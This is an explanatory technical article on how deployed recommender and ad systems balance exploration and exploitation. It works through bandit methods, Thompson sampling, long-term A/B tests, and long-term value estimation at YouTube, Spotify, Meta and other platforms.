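# Exploration and exploitation in deployed systems that learn from user feedback over long periods

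## How a deployed system learns from its users

Many online services learn from the people who use them. A video site picks clips, a navigation app picks routes, an AI-model router picks which language model will answer a request, and a chat assistant picks its words. People react by clicking, leaving or asking again, and a training program uses these reactions to change what the software picks next time. All of these services face a trade-off between exploitation, which means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploration, which means choosing an action or deploying a new version of the system partly to learn how well it works. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1930s. A service that never explores can permanently miss its best option, but exploring will give some people worse results along the way.

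When operators judge success over weeks or months, a service's choices can change its users' tastes or what its suppliers produce during that time. Some of those changes raise the measured success without making the service any better.

### The learning cycle

Video recommendation is a convenient example because Google engineers have described a working system in detail. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model then in use at YouTube that nominated videos for the homepage and the side panel. The model is old, but its learning cycle is standard.

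The cycle begins with a situation, called a state. When a user opens the homepage, the software condenses that person's viewing history, along with details such as the device and the time, into a list of numbers. The system then chooses an action using a policy, a rule (usually a trained model) for what to do in each situation. YouTube's policy assigned probabilities across millions of videos and selected a handful. The user responds, say by clicking on the third video and watching six minutes of it. Software converts this behaviour into a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. At YouTube, a recommended video that the user did not click earned zero, and training used the total reward over the following four to ten hours of activity. Training adjusts the policy so that choices that preceded a high reward become more probable in similar situations. Engineers then put the new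 policy into service, and the system logs its choices for the next round of training. At YouTube, new events reached the training data in under 24 hours.

Engineers decide what goes into the reward, and small decisions there matter a lot. YouTube now lists watch and search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys among its main signals, but does not give their weights. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) gives an explicit formula for a music streaming feed, whose recommender was trained on logged listening data. The reward for each track is 1 if the listener pressed "like", plus one tenth of the fraction played. One like therefore counts as much as ten complete plays, and a listener who enjoys every track but never presses "like" adds at most 0.1 per track.

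### Results exist only for what the system chose

If a recommender never shows a user a particular video, it can't learn from its logs whether the user would have loved it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls this bandit feedback, meaning that the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. With full feedback, it would see the payoffs of all the actions it could have taken, just as an investor who bought one share can look up afterwards how the others did.

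Game-playing programs can try out moves in millions of simulated matches. Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation of YouTube's users unworkable, so they could learn the reward of an untried recommendation only by showing it to a real person. Eight years later, Matveev and colleagues built a simulated listener, but they trained it on logs from an earlier policy. They warn that such a model can be very inaccurate about choices the earlier policy seldom made.

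The gap in the data matters because a new policy picks up the old one's biases. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with ten items, whose rewards ran from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The old policy favoured the worst items and chose item 1 ten times as often as item 10. A new policy trained naively on those logs chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. That product is 1 × 10 for the worst item and 10 × 1 for the best, so the new policy chooses these two items equally often, about 4.5% of the time each.

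The usual remedy is to weight each logged result by the new policy's probability of making that choice divided by the old policy's, so that results of rare choices count for more. In the simulation, this recovered the best item. On YouTube, it nearly tripled the share of nominations going to videos outside the old model's top ranks. But weighting can't help with items the old policy never chose, because they have no logged results.

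*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which users react only to the items they are shown, training on those reactions strengthens the profile of what they already watch, and the next page offers more of it. Much of the catalogue is therefore never shown.

### Lock-in

Suppose 10% of the people who see item A will click on it, and 12% of those who see item B will, but nobody knows these rates in advance. The system shows each item 20 times. By chance, A gets 3 clicks and B gets 1, so the system estimates their click rates at 15% and 5%. If it always picks the item with the higher estimate, it will now show A.

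More data is unlikely to correct the mistake. A's average falls from 15% towards its true 10%, which is still twice B's estimate, and B's estimate stays at 5% because the system no longer shows B. The system would show B again only if A's average dropped below 5%, and the chance of that ever happening is about 3%. Otherwise it keeps showing A and gets about 100,000 clicks per million showings, when B would have brought 120,000.

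Those missing 20,000 clicks are the system's regret, the reward lost by comparison with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, define it for T showings as

Regret(T) = μ* × T − E[μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ* is the true average reward of the best option, μ(a_t) is the true average reward of the option the system picks at showing t, and E denotes an expected value. For a system stuck on A, regret after a million showings is 0.12 × 1,000,000 − 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 20,000, and it grows by another 20,000 with every further million. With a good exploring algorithm, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so the loss per showing shrinks towards zero.

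Ordinary bad luck is enough to put a system in this position. At these click rates, A is ahead after 20 showings each in about 32% of cases, although the system often corrects itself when the lead is narrow. Banihashem and colleagues studied systems that always pick the option with the higher average. They proved that when the two true rates are close, the probability that such a system never picks the better option again is at least of the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of initial showings of each option. A longer trial therefore helps only slowly, since four times as many showings halve that bound.

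Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, explain why the trap holds. Suppose there is a second possible world in which A's rate is still 10% but B's really is 5%. Showing A produces the same results in both worlds, so a system that shows only A can never find out which one it is in. They call the second world a decoy, and prove that for any finite set of possible worlds, pure exploitation can get stuck permanently if and only if a decoy exists. Outside knowledge that links the options can rule decoys out. If the system's designers knew that the two click rates add up to 22%, they could work out from A's 10% that B's rate is 12%.

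Variety among users can also help a system explore, since different people lead even a purely exploiting system to try different things. Slivkins and colleagues show that this variety provides enough exploration in some mathematical models but not in others, and they describe the results of large-scale experiments as mixed. An operator may find it hard to tell whether users are varied enough, because a system stuck on an inferior item produces much the same logs as one that has correctly found the best item.

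The solution is to keep showing B some of the time. Suppose B gets another 1,000 showings. If B is as bad as it looks, the test loses about 50 clicks. If B's true rate is 12%, its average climbs to nearly 12%, and the system can gain 20,000 clicks per million showings from then on. The test is clearly worthwhile for the operator, but less clearly so for the thousand people in it, who may see a worse option while later users get most of the benefit. Slivkins and colleagues list this among the practical objections to exploring on human users.

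### When an action changes what comes next

The example assumes that each showing does not change later situations. A learning problem is called a bandit (after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit") when it makes this assumption and the learner observes only the reward of the action it chose. In a contextual bandit, the learner also has information about each user before it chooses, but the assumption still holds. Matveev and colleagues describe the contextual bandit as reinforcement learning with a single step.

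Full reinforcement learning drops the bandit assumption that a choice does not affect later situations. In a music feed, for example, each recommended track and the listener's reaction to it join the listening history, which informs the next recommendation. Accounting for these effects can change which action is best. Suppose a sensational clip earns a reward of 1, after which the user leaves, while the first lesson of a course earns 0.6 and the user stays for two more lessons at 0.3 each. A bandit learner selects the clip because its immediate reward is higher, even though the lessons earn 1.2 over the whole visit.

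Which of them a reinforcement learner prefers depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that multiplies a later reward once for every step of delay. Training then tries to raise the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the lessons are worth 0.6 + 0.27 + 0.243, or about 1.11, which is more than the clip. With γ = 0.5, they are worth about 0.83, which is less than the clip. The two are worth the same at roughly γ = 0.76. Setting γ = 0 produces a myopic learner, which is trained only on the immediate reward of each action.

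The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). Engineers call this sum the effective horizon and use it as a rule of thumb for roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Steps beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 they carry about 35% of the total weight.

The length of time a discount factor γ covers depends on how long each step lasts. Matveev and colleagues use γ = 0.9 with one track per step, which gives an effective horizon of ten tracks, perhaps half an hour of listening. With one step per day, the same γ would give a horizon of ten days. Their training also treats each unbroken run of recommended tracks as a separate session, so anything that happens after a session ends doesn't count, however high γ is. The choice of γ doesn't always reflect a view about how much the future matters; Chen and colleagues, for example,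 applied discounting to reduce the statistical noise in their training.

How far ahead a reward reaches also depends on the time window, the period after an action over which its results count in the reward. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), working at Pinterest, define an ideal reward for each recommendation of 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set period, and 0 if not. They regard this reward as too sparse and too delayed to optimise directly. Their objective also discounts these rewards from step to step, so it has both a window and a discount factor, γ. The window determines which results can count in a single reward, while γ determines how much credit an action gets for the rewards of later steps. With a seven-day window, even a learner with γ = 0 can be rewarded for something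 that happens six days after its action.

### Effects beyond the task

A video recommender's task is to find videos that suit the viewer, and a navigation app's task is to get the driver to the destination quickly. A system has effects beyond its task when its choices change something other than how well it does that task.

A recommender can change what people like, so that next month they click on different things. It can also change what suppliers make. On a large short-video platform, Su and colleagues compared the ordinary recommender with a version that reserved slots for new and little-seen videos. More videos found an audience under the second version, and the gap kept widening because creators in that group went on to make more such videos than creators in the comparison group. Deployed systems can also affect third parties and shared resources. When an app sends a thousand drivers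 down a side street, they take up road space that other drivers need and bring noise to residents who have never used the app.

Any popular service has effects like these. Training rewards them only where the change in users, suppliers or surroundings raises the measured reward. Showing that a deployed policy has learned to produce them also requires evidence that training on that increase in reward altered what the policy chooses. The creators' response on the video platform is evidence only that the system had an effect. Engineers had deliberately reserved the slots, and the experiment gives no sign that any model had learned to influence creators.

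## Methods of exploration in live services

A service can avoid lock-in by sometimes showing an option that looks worse on current evidence. Methods differ in how they pick that option, how often they show it, and how long each experiment lasts. Some vary a single recommendation, while others keep a whole policy in place for weeks, which gives users time to change in response.

### A fixed share of random choices

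The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the system picks the option with the highest estimated reward, and with probability ε it picks at random from all the options. Items A and B from the earlier example have true click rates of 10% and 12%, but unlucky first estimates of 15% and 5%. If ε is 0.02, B gets half of the random choices, or about 10,000 showings per million, which is more than enough for its average to rise to about 12%. The system then shows B 99% of the time. It shows A the other 1%, which loses about 200 clicks per million showings. Operators can reduce that loss by lowering ε over time.

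Epsilon-greedy explores inefficiently because it tests hopeless options as often as promising ones. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. One has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, another 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. The option with 400 successes is almost certainly not the best, but the one with only five trials might be. Epsilon-greedy gives both the same number of random trials. In a catalogue of millions, most random choices would go to items with almost no chance of being the best.

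### Upper confidence bounds

Upper-confidence-bound methods steer exploration towards uncertain options by adding a bonus to each estimate. One simple version is

score = average reward + α/√n

where n is the number of times the system has shown the option and α sets the size of the bonus. The system always picks the highest score. With α = 1 and 20 showings each, A scores 0.15 + 0.22 = 0.37 and B scores 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27, so the system shows A. A's bonus then shrinks with each showing. If A has 4 clicks after 40 showings, its score is 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26, and the system goes back to B.

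Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, extended this idea to personalised choices. Their algorithm, LinUCB, scores article a for a user with features x as

score(a) = xᵀθₐ + α√(xᵀMₐ⁻¹x)

The weights θₐ come from fitting a linear model to the article's past clicks, so xᵀθₐ is the predicted click rate for this user. The matrix Mₐ starts as the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ each time someone sees the article. The square root shrinks as more users similar to this one see the article.

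The test of LinUCB on Yahoo's front page only replayed old data. In May 2009, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to some of its visitors, and the replay went through about 36 million of these visits. It counted a visit, and let the algorithm learn from the result, only when the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had actually seen. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, the counted visits were a fair sample.

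LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy algorithm that ignored who the user was. Most of that gain came from personalisation, since epsilon-greedy with the same user features beat that baseline by 10.8%. The exploration rule mattered more when data was scarce. LinUCB beat personalised epsilon-greedy by about 1.5% when both could learn from all the data, and by 9.5% when they could learn from only 1% of it. The replay assumed that visits were independent of one another, so it could not measure whether an article changed what its readers clicked on later.

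### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling was first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. The system keeps a range of plausible values for each option's success rate, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with a wide range will sometimes produce a high draw, so the system still tries it.

For clicks, the usual way to describe the range is a beta distribution. An option with s clicks and f showings without a click has the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which starts at Beta(1, 1), where every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. One step for items A and B goes as follows:

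1. A has 3 clicks in 20 showings, so its distribution is Beta(4, 18), with a mean of 18%. B has 1 click in 20, which gives Beta(2, 20) and a mean of 9%.
2. The system draws a rate from each distribution, say 0.11 for A and 0.13 for B. B's draw is higher, so the next user sees B.
3. If the user clicks, B's distribution becomes Beta(3, 20). If not, it becomes Beta(2, 21). A's distribution stays the same.

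Before this step, B had about a 17% chance of producing the higher draw. A click on B raises that chance to about 31%, while showing B without getting a click lowers it to about 16%. Thompson sampling picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the evidence so far. In the three-option example, Russo and colleagues calculate that it would pick the leader 82% of the time and the barely tested option 18% of the time, and would almost never pick the option with 400 successes.

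As data accumulates, the distributions narrow and the system explores less, which is a drawback if users' tastes keep changing. Russo and colleagues suggest discarding old results or gradually reducing their weight, so that the system never becomes too certain to explore. These methods help a system keep up with change, but they are based on the assumption that the change happens by itself, and they do not help the system work out whether its own choices caused it.

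The starting distribution in Thompson sampling can matter a great deal. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Roblox, a gaming platform that uses Thompson sampling to choose thumbnail images. If an established thumbnail has a known success rate of 5%, a new one that starts at Beta(1, 1) will beat it on 95% of draws. Live systems often update only every two to eight hours, so a poor new thumbnail could take most of the traffic until the next update.

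Their remedy is to set the starting distribution so that a new thumbnail beats the current leader with a chosen probability, such as 3%. In a 20-day live experiment, this raised the main success measure by up to 0.20% and cut what they call regretted impressions by 21%. However, the older method also erased the history of every existing thumbnail whenever a new one arrived, so some of the gain may have come from keeping that history.

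### The neural linear bandit

Separate counts for each option are not enough when a service has millions of items and wants to personalise its choices. The neural linear bandit adds Thompson sampling to the neural network that already ranks the items. Su and colleagues built one for a short-video platform, where the network predicted whether a user would finish a video. It works in five steps:

1. The network turns a user u and a video a into a list of 128 numbers, φ(u, a), taken from its last layer before the final prediction.
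2. During training, the system adds every logged example to a matrix, C = λI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant. Su and colleagues call C the covariance matrix.
3. At the end of each training run, the system inverts C. It can then calculate the uncertainty of any prediction as the variance v(u, a) = σ²φᵀC⁻¹φ, where σ² is a constant that sets the amount of exploration.
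4. When a user arrives, the system draws a score for each candidate video from a normal distribution, with the network's own prediction as its mean and v(u, a) as its variance.
5. The system ranks the videos by these draws, shows the top ones and logs the user's reactions for the next training run.

The expression φᵀC⁻¹φ has the same form as the one under the square root in LinUCB. LinUCB turns it into a fixed bonus, while the neural linear bandit uses it to set the spread of a random draw. The calculation takes little compute because it covers only the last layer. However, it assumes the 128 numbers are correct, so it can miss uncertainty from earlier in the network.

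Su and colleagues found that the variance tended to be higher for newer and less popular videos but was almost unrelated to how active the user was, so their system mainly explored unfamiliar videos. In a six-week live test, the system modestly increased positive reactions to new videos.

LinkedIn now uses a similar method to choose marketing messages in its feed. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates how much difference a message makes compared with sending nothing. The system explores by sampling from the range of plausible values for that difference, and engineers can switch this exploration on or off without retraining the network. In a live test, the system raised LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value by 7.2%. It also included a new way of dividing up limited message slots, so we can't tell from this figure how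 much exploration contributed.

### Sampling from the policy

Some policies produce probabilities directly, and the system can explore simply by drawing from them. The YouTube recommender of 2018 worked this way. It gave each video a score for the current user and converted the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a | s) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all videos

A later version of this recommender filled some places with the most probable videos and drew the rest at random according to these probabilities.

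A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the service usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the tokens' scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If the only two possible tokens score 2 and 0, the weaker one has a 12% chance at temperature 1 and a 27% chance at temperature 2. When developers train an assistant on users' reactions, this randomness produces different answers to compare. If they don't, the system learns nothing from the added variety.

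Softmax probabilities depend on an option's score and do not separately account for how much evidence supports it. A video with a low score after ten showings is as unlikely to appear as one with the same score after ten million. Training also tends to concentrate probability on a few high-scoring choices. Engineers can counter this with an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours policies with more evenly spread probabilities.

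Sampling picks each option with a known probability, so engineers can reweight the logs to evaluate or train a different policy. This is another advantage over upper confidence bound methods, which always pick the option with the highest score.

### Traffic reserved for new items

An operator can also reserve places for new items, which guarantees exploration whatever the main model predicts. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind at Google. New items compete only with one another for the reserved traffic, so they do not have to beat items that are already popular.

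Some new items will find an audience without help and others never will, so giving each the same number of showings would be inefficient. The Google system predicts how likely the main recommender is to start recommending each item unaided after a given number of showings. Items with good prospects get only as many showings as they seem to need, and middling items get the maximum. Items with poor prospects still get some, in proportion to users' feedback, in case the prediction is wrong. Wang and colleagues report that the system moved traffic towards less popular items, but they give no figures for its effect on users.

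### Comparing whole policies

All of these methods can explore within one policy by varying choices from one request to the next. Operators also explore between policies. In an A/B test, they randomly divide users into groups, called arms, and give each arm a different policy for days, weeks or months. They then compare the arms and usually keep the policy with the best results.

Some effects appear only after many similar choices in a row. Suppose people learn to ignore all ads after a month of low-quality ones. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.01, the chance that one user gets 30 random choices in a row is 1 in 10⁶⁰. Nearly all users will have seen almost the same mix of ads, so the logs contain no group that saw a month of bad ads. An A/B test can measure the effect because it shows one group bad ads for the whole month and another group good ones.

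Russo and colleagues illustrate the same point with a chain of positions. A learner starts in the middle, ten steps from either end, and does not know which end has the reward. If it chooses a direction at random at every step, it will go straight to the reward only once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it picks a direction at the start and keeps to it, one attempt is enough to locate the reward, because if one end is empty, the reward must be at the other. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, call this kind of sustained experiment deep exploration. Thompson sampling can do it too, provided the system draws a whole policy and follows it for an extended period.

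Google has used long experiments to find out how seeing ads changes people's later behavior. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a design in which one group saw a new ad arrangement continuously, typically for about three months. Each day, the researchers also picked a fresh random group from people who normally saw the old arrangement and showed them the new one for that day only. Both groups saw the same arrangement on any given day, so a difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

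The paper *Focus on the Long-Term* reports on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's readiness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which the paper attributes to the quality of the ads they had previously viewed or clicked. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile interface by about 50% over two years.

In this case, a long experiment showed that treating users better was also good for business, but the same method could show that treating them worse is. For example, an operator who judged the arms by clicks would keep a policy that raised long-term clicks by making people less careful about what they clicked on.

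Exploring between policies is slow and resource-intensive because each long study gives only one data point about one policy. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that splitting users into groups also fails to capture effects on advertisers, because the same advertisers serve both groups.

### Exploring to widen a user's interests

The exploration described so far aims to reduce the system's uncertainty. A recommender can also explore to help a user find new interests, and the two aims can call for different choices. For someone who watches only football, a famous cooking video may introduce a new subject, but the system learns little about the video by showing it. Showing the same viewer a football clip uploaded that morning would reduce the system's uncertainty about the clip without introducing a new subject.

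Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested this second aim on a Google platform with billions of users. Their starting point was a recommender that chose from 10 million items, and they tried three changes to its training:

- **Entropy bonus:** training favoured more evenly spread probabilities.
- **Discovery boost:** training multiplied the reward by four when a user responded well to an item from a new topic. An item that the user ignored still earned nothing, however surprising it was.
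- **History flag:** in addition to the boost, the recommender's record of each user marked the items that had led to such discoveries.

The researchers sorted items into 10,000 topics and counted a topic as new if the user had not engaged with it in the past seven days. Cooking would therefore count as new for someone who returned to cooking videos after a ten-day break.

In offline tests, the discovery boost and the stronger of two entropy bonuses made recommendations about equally varied. In live tests, the entropy bonus brought no significant improvement in the platform's main measure of user enjoyment. The discovery boost significantly improved that measure in a six-week test and increased the number of days on which people came back. Adding the history flag brought further gains in a two-week test, in which more occasional users became frequent ones. When the researchers defined novelty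 by an item's creator instead of its topic, the boost had no clear effect on enjoyment.

People in the boosted group also engaged with more topics than the comparison group, and the gap widened over the six weeks. The recommender may have uncovered interests that people already had, or repeated exposure may have created new ones. Counts of topics can't distinguish between these explanations. Engineers changed the reward to favour engagement with new topics, and the retrained policy produced more of it, as intended. This was a change in what people watched, but not necessarily a lasting change in what they like.

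There may be a limit to how much novelty a person benefits from. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define saturation as the point where more exploration no longer increases a user's benefit, or in symbols

∂E[U | E] / ∂E ≤ 0

where U is the benefit to the user and the E after the bar is the level of exploration. They ran four standard recommendation models on public logs of film ratings and music listening, and sorted the resulting recommendations by how varied they were. As a measure of benefit, they mainly used how often a list contained the item that the user actually chose next. More variety often brought no improvement beyond a moderate level, and for some models it made the results worse. Users with short histories seemed to reach saturation sooner.

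This is weak evidence about how people react to novelty. The people in the logs never saw these recommendations, so the study measured how well varied lists predicted past behaviour. The finding about short histories could also be a statistical artefact. The researchers defined a user's saturation point as the first increase in variety that brought no gain. When a user has few records, there may be no successful predictions at several levels in a row, and the method would count that as early saturation even if the person enjoyed novelty.

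A better test would randomly assign different amounts of novelty to live users. In the closest result, from Chen and colleagues, a stronger entropy bonus gave slightly worse live results than a weaker one. This is consistent with a limit on novelty for users on average, but it does not show whether newcomers reach that limit sooner.

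## Learning from outcomes that arrive weeks or months later

A click arrives within seconds, but a podcast service may care more about whether someone still listens to a show two months after discovering it. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues note in *Impatient Bandits* (2023) that platforms increasingly judge success by such long-term outcomes. Subscription services want people to stay subscribed, and social platforms want regular use over weeks or months.

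Late outcomes slow learning. If engineers wait for full 60-day results before designing each new policy, they can try only about six policies in succession in a year. They can compare more ideas by running several policies side by side, but they must still wait for a result before building on it. The delay is worst for new content, since a show released today will have no 60-day results for two months.

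When an outcome arrives late, it is also hard to tell which earlier actions contributed to it. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes an imaginary listener who discovers a podcast on the search page, sees it recommended again later, and still listens to it after 60 days. The search page recommendation may have been valuable only because later ones reminded the listener of the show. At a large company, different teams may be responsible for these recommendations.

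A single action's effect is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in people's behaviour. Maystre and colleagues liken measuring it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They had data from a live test in which each user received one recommendation from one of two policies, and the policies differed clearly in their long-term results. But when they looked only at total podcast listening over the next 60 days, they could not tell the policies apart, even with a sample of 2.56 million.

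Engineers work around these problems by making assumptions about users. Their methods can allow for a person who changes, for example by forming a listening habit. But engineers still have to assume that people will respond much as people with similar histories did in the logs.

### Spotify's estimates of long-term value

Maystre and colleagues built a podcast recommender for Spotify that estimates the long-term value of each recommendation. They define Q(s, a) as the expected total reward from a user in state s if the system recommends show a now and the existing policy makes every other choice, both now and later. Picking the show with the highest Q improves on the existing policy if the estimates are accurate. One team can therefore improve its own part of the app while treating the rest as fixed.

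The user's state has three parts:

- **Tastes:** a list of numbers that changes slowly and summarises what the person likes.
- **Context:** details such as the time of day and recent activity in the app.
- **Relationship with each show:** a record of how often and how recently the person has listened to it.

The relationship record is a set of moving averages, each updated once a day:

new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × (1 if the user listened today, 0 if not)

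With α = 0.9, a first listen raises the average from 0 to 0.1, and a day without listening then lowers it to 0.09. Comparing averages with different values of α distinguishes a recent burst of listening from a long-standing habit.

The system uses this record to work out how much a recommendation adds. Without discounting, which Spotify left out in practice, the formula is

gain = [P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not)] × [1 + V(after listening) − V(after not listening)]

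where V is the number of later days on which the user is likely to play the show. Suppose a devoted fan has a 90% chance of playing a show today anyway, and a 92% chance if the app recommends it. The recommendation changes the probability by only 0.02, and one more listen hardly affects the fan's habit, so the gain is small.

For shows that the user has never tried, the formula becomes simpler, because people rarely come across a particular new show by themselves. Spotify checked this by choosing shows for a group of users and then not displaying the recommendations. These users were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show as people who saw the recommendation. The score for a new show is therefore roughly

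score = P(listen if recommended) × (1 + expected return days)

If a comedy show has a 10% chance of a first listen and two expected return days, it scores 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. A news show with a 6% chance and nine expected return days scores 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.6. Spotify's system would recommend the news show, while a myopic learner, which considers only the chance of a first listen, would recommend the comedy show.

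To predict return days, the researchers looked at people who had discovered each show anywhere on Spotify at least 60 days earlier, and fitted a linear model to their tastes. They chose 60 days because it was long enough for habits to appear and short enough for practical experiments.

This approach depends on two independence assumptions. The first is that recommending a show does not change how much the user listens to other shows. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false, since a new podcast can displace an old one. The second, called surrogacy, is that a recommendation affects later listening only through the relationship record. This implies that someone who finds a show on the home page will form the same habit as a similar person who searched for it. The underlying model also assumes that people leave Spotify at a fixed rate whatever it recommends, so it does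 not credit recommendations for keeping subscribers.

In the first live test, each user received one recommendation from a small set of shows, and the researchers tracked users' listening for 60 days. All four policies in the test picked the same show for about 37% of users. Among the rest, the long-term policy raised listening to the recommended show by 81% compared with the short-term policy, although fewer people tried the show. The predicted return days closely matched the observed ones, which supports the surrogacy assumption, at least for these shows and this period.

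A nine-week test then applied the policy to a whole row of home-screen recommendations, drawn from tens of thousands of shows. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than in the comparison group, so the new listening did not simply replace other podcasts. It may have replaced some music listening, which the reported measures did not cover. The full benefit took many weeks to appear, so a short test would have underestimated it.

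Spotify's method also needs far less data because it looks only at the recommended show. The estimate based on all podcast listening had a standard error more than 350 times as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so that estimate would need more than 120,000 times as much data to be as precise. But Spotify's method relies on assumptions, including that a recommendation does not displace other listening. If it does, Spotify's estimate will be too high, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

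### Temporal-difference learning in Meta's ad auctions

Spotify's method has to wait 60 days for each complete training example. Temporal-difference learning shortens the wait by using later estimates to correct earlier ones. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues applied it to advertising at Meta in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

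In Meta's existing auction, an ad's score was the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of an immediate conversion, such as a purchase or a subscription. The researchers kept this score and added an estimate of the total conversions to expect, both now and later:

new score = (1 − α) × auction score + α × Q(s, a)

They trained Q with an algorithm called SARSA, which works on pairs of successive ads shown to the same user. For each pair, it moves the estimate for the earlier ad towards

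target = r + γ^τ × Q(next state, next ad)

where r is 1 if the earlier ad led to a conversion and 0 if not, and τ is the number of days between the ads. Suppose a user ignores an ad on Monday and sees another on Thursday, when the estimate of expected conversions is 0.05. With γ = 0.8, the target for Monday's ad is 0 + 0.8³ × 0.05, or about 0.026. The system can make this update on Thursday without knowing whether the user will ever buy anything. Repeated updates pass the value of a purchase back to the ads that preceded it, but they pass back errors in the later estimates too.

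Xu and colleagues call their method one-step policy improvement because it estimates the existing policy's value and then adjusts that policy once. They prove that, if Q is exact, the adjusted policy produces at least as many expected discounted conversions as the existing one. The proof relies on the fact that an ad can displace the auction's winner only if it has a higher Q to make up for its lower auction score. In practice, the researchers kept Q's contribution below 8% of the total score to limit commercial risk. If that limit held for every ad, an ad could win only if its auction score was within about 8% of the highest.

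The system had a shorter time horizon than Spotify's. It stored 15 days of each user's interactions, and the researchers chose a discount factor (γ) of about 0.8 to match. At that value, a conversion 15 days later has about 3.5% of the weight of an immediate one, and the effective horizon is five days. The researchers were working on a version that could store up to 60 days.

In a six-week live test with about 40 million users in each group, the new policy raised conversions by 4% to 10% while showing almost the same number of ads. It is unclear how much of this gain came from accounting for future conversions, because Q also counts immediate ones. Adding Q to the score therefore gives conversions more weight relative to bids, which alone could have raised the total. A third group with γ = 0 would have separated the two effects, but the test compared only the new policy with the old one.

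The method assumes that each user's interests develop independently of other users', so it does not account for trends that spread between friends. It also assumes that the patterns in the stored data still hold when the system uses them. Meta retrained the model every 12 hours to keep up with changes, but retraining helps only with changes already in the data.

### Predicting the outcome from early signals

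Another way to avoid the wait is to use a proxy, an early signal that stands in for the later outcome. For example, a podcast service could count how many people return to a show the day after discovering it. This is quick to measure, but it leaves out everything that happens from the third day onwards.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) extends the Spotify method that McDonald and colleagues introduced two years earlier. The method uses each day's listening data as it arrives. For each show, the system keeps a range of plausible values for the share of people who, after discovering it, will listen on each of the next 60 days. The starting ranges and the correlations between days come from older shows. If older shows with strong second weeks usually had strong eighth weeks too, a new show with a strong second week gets a higher forecast for its eighth, but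 the range for that week stays wide until more data arrives.

The system then explores by Thompson sampling. It draws one plausible 60-day curve for each show, adds up the expected days of listening, and recommends the show with the highest total. The next day it updates all the curves with the new data.

How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the early signal and the final outcome. Suppose no final results are available yet, but so many people have tried a show that its early signal is known precisely. In the model's simplest case, the remaining uncertainty about the show's long-term value, measured as a standard deviation, is √(1 − ρ²) times its starting value. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 44% of the uncertainty, and 0.5 leaves 87%. Having more people try the show cannot reduce this uncertainty further until later results come in. Zhang and colleagues prove that their upper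 limit on regret shrinks by the same factor, apart from a small rounding term.

They tested the method in a simulation that drew on real listening records for 200 shows:

- **Next-day proxy:** a system that learned only from next-day returns kept making costly mistakes, and its regret went on rising steadily.
- **Waiting for full results:** a system that used only completed 60-day outcomes did about as badly until day 60, then improved.
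- **Using each day's data:** the new method did almost as well as an imaginary system that saw all 60 days at once.

The new method's advantage depended on the correlations from older shows. When the researchers replaced them with an uninformative starting point, the method did about as badly as waiting for full results.

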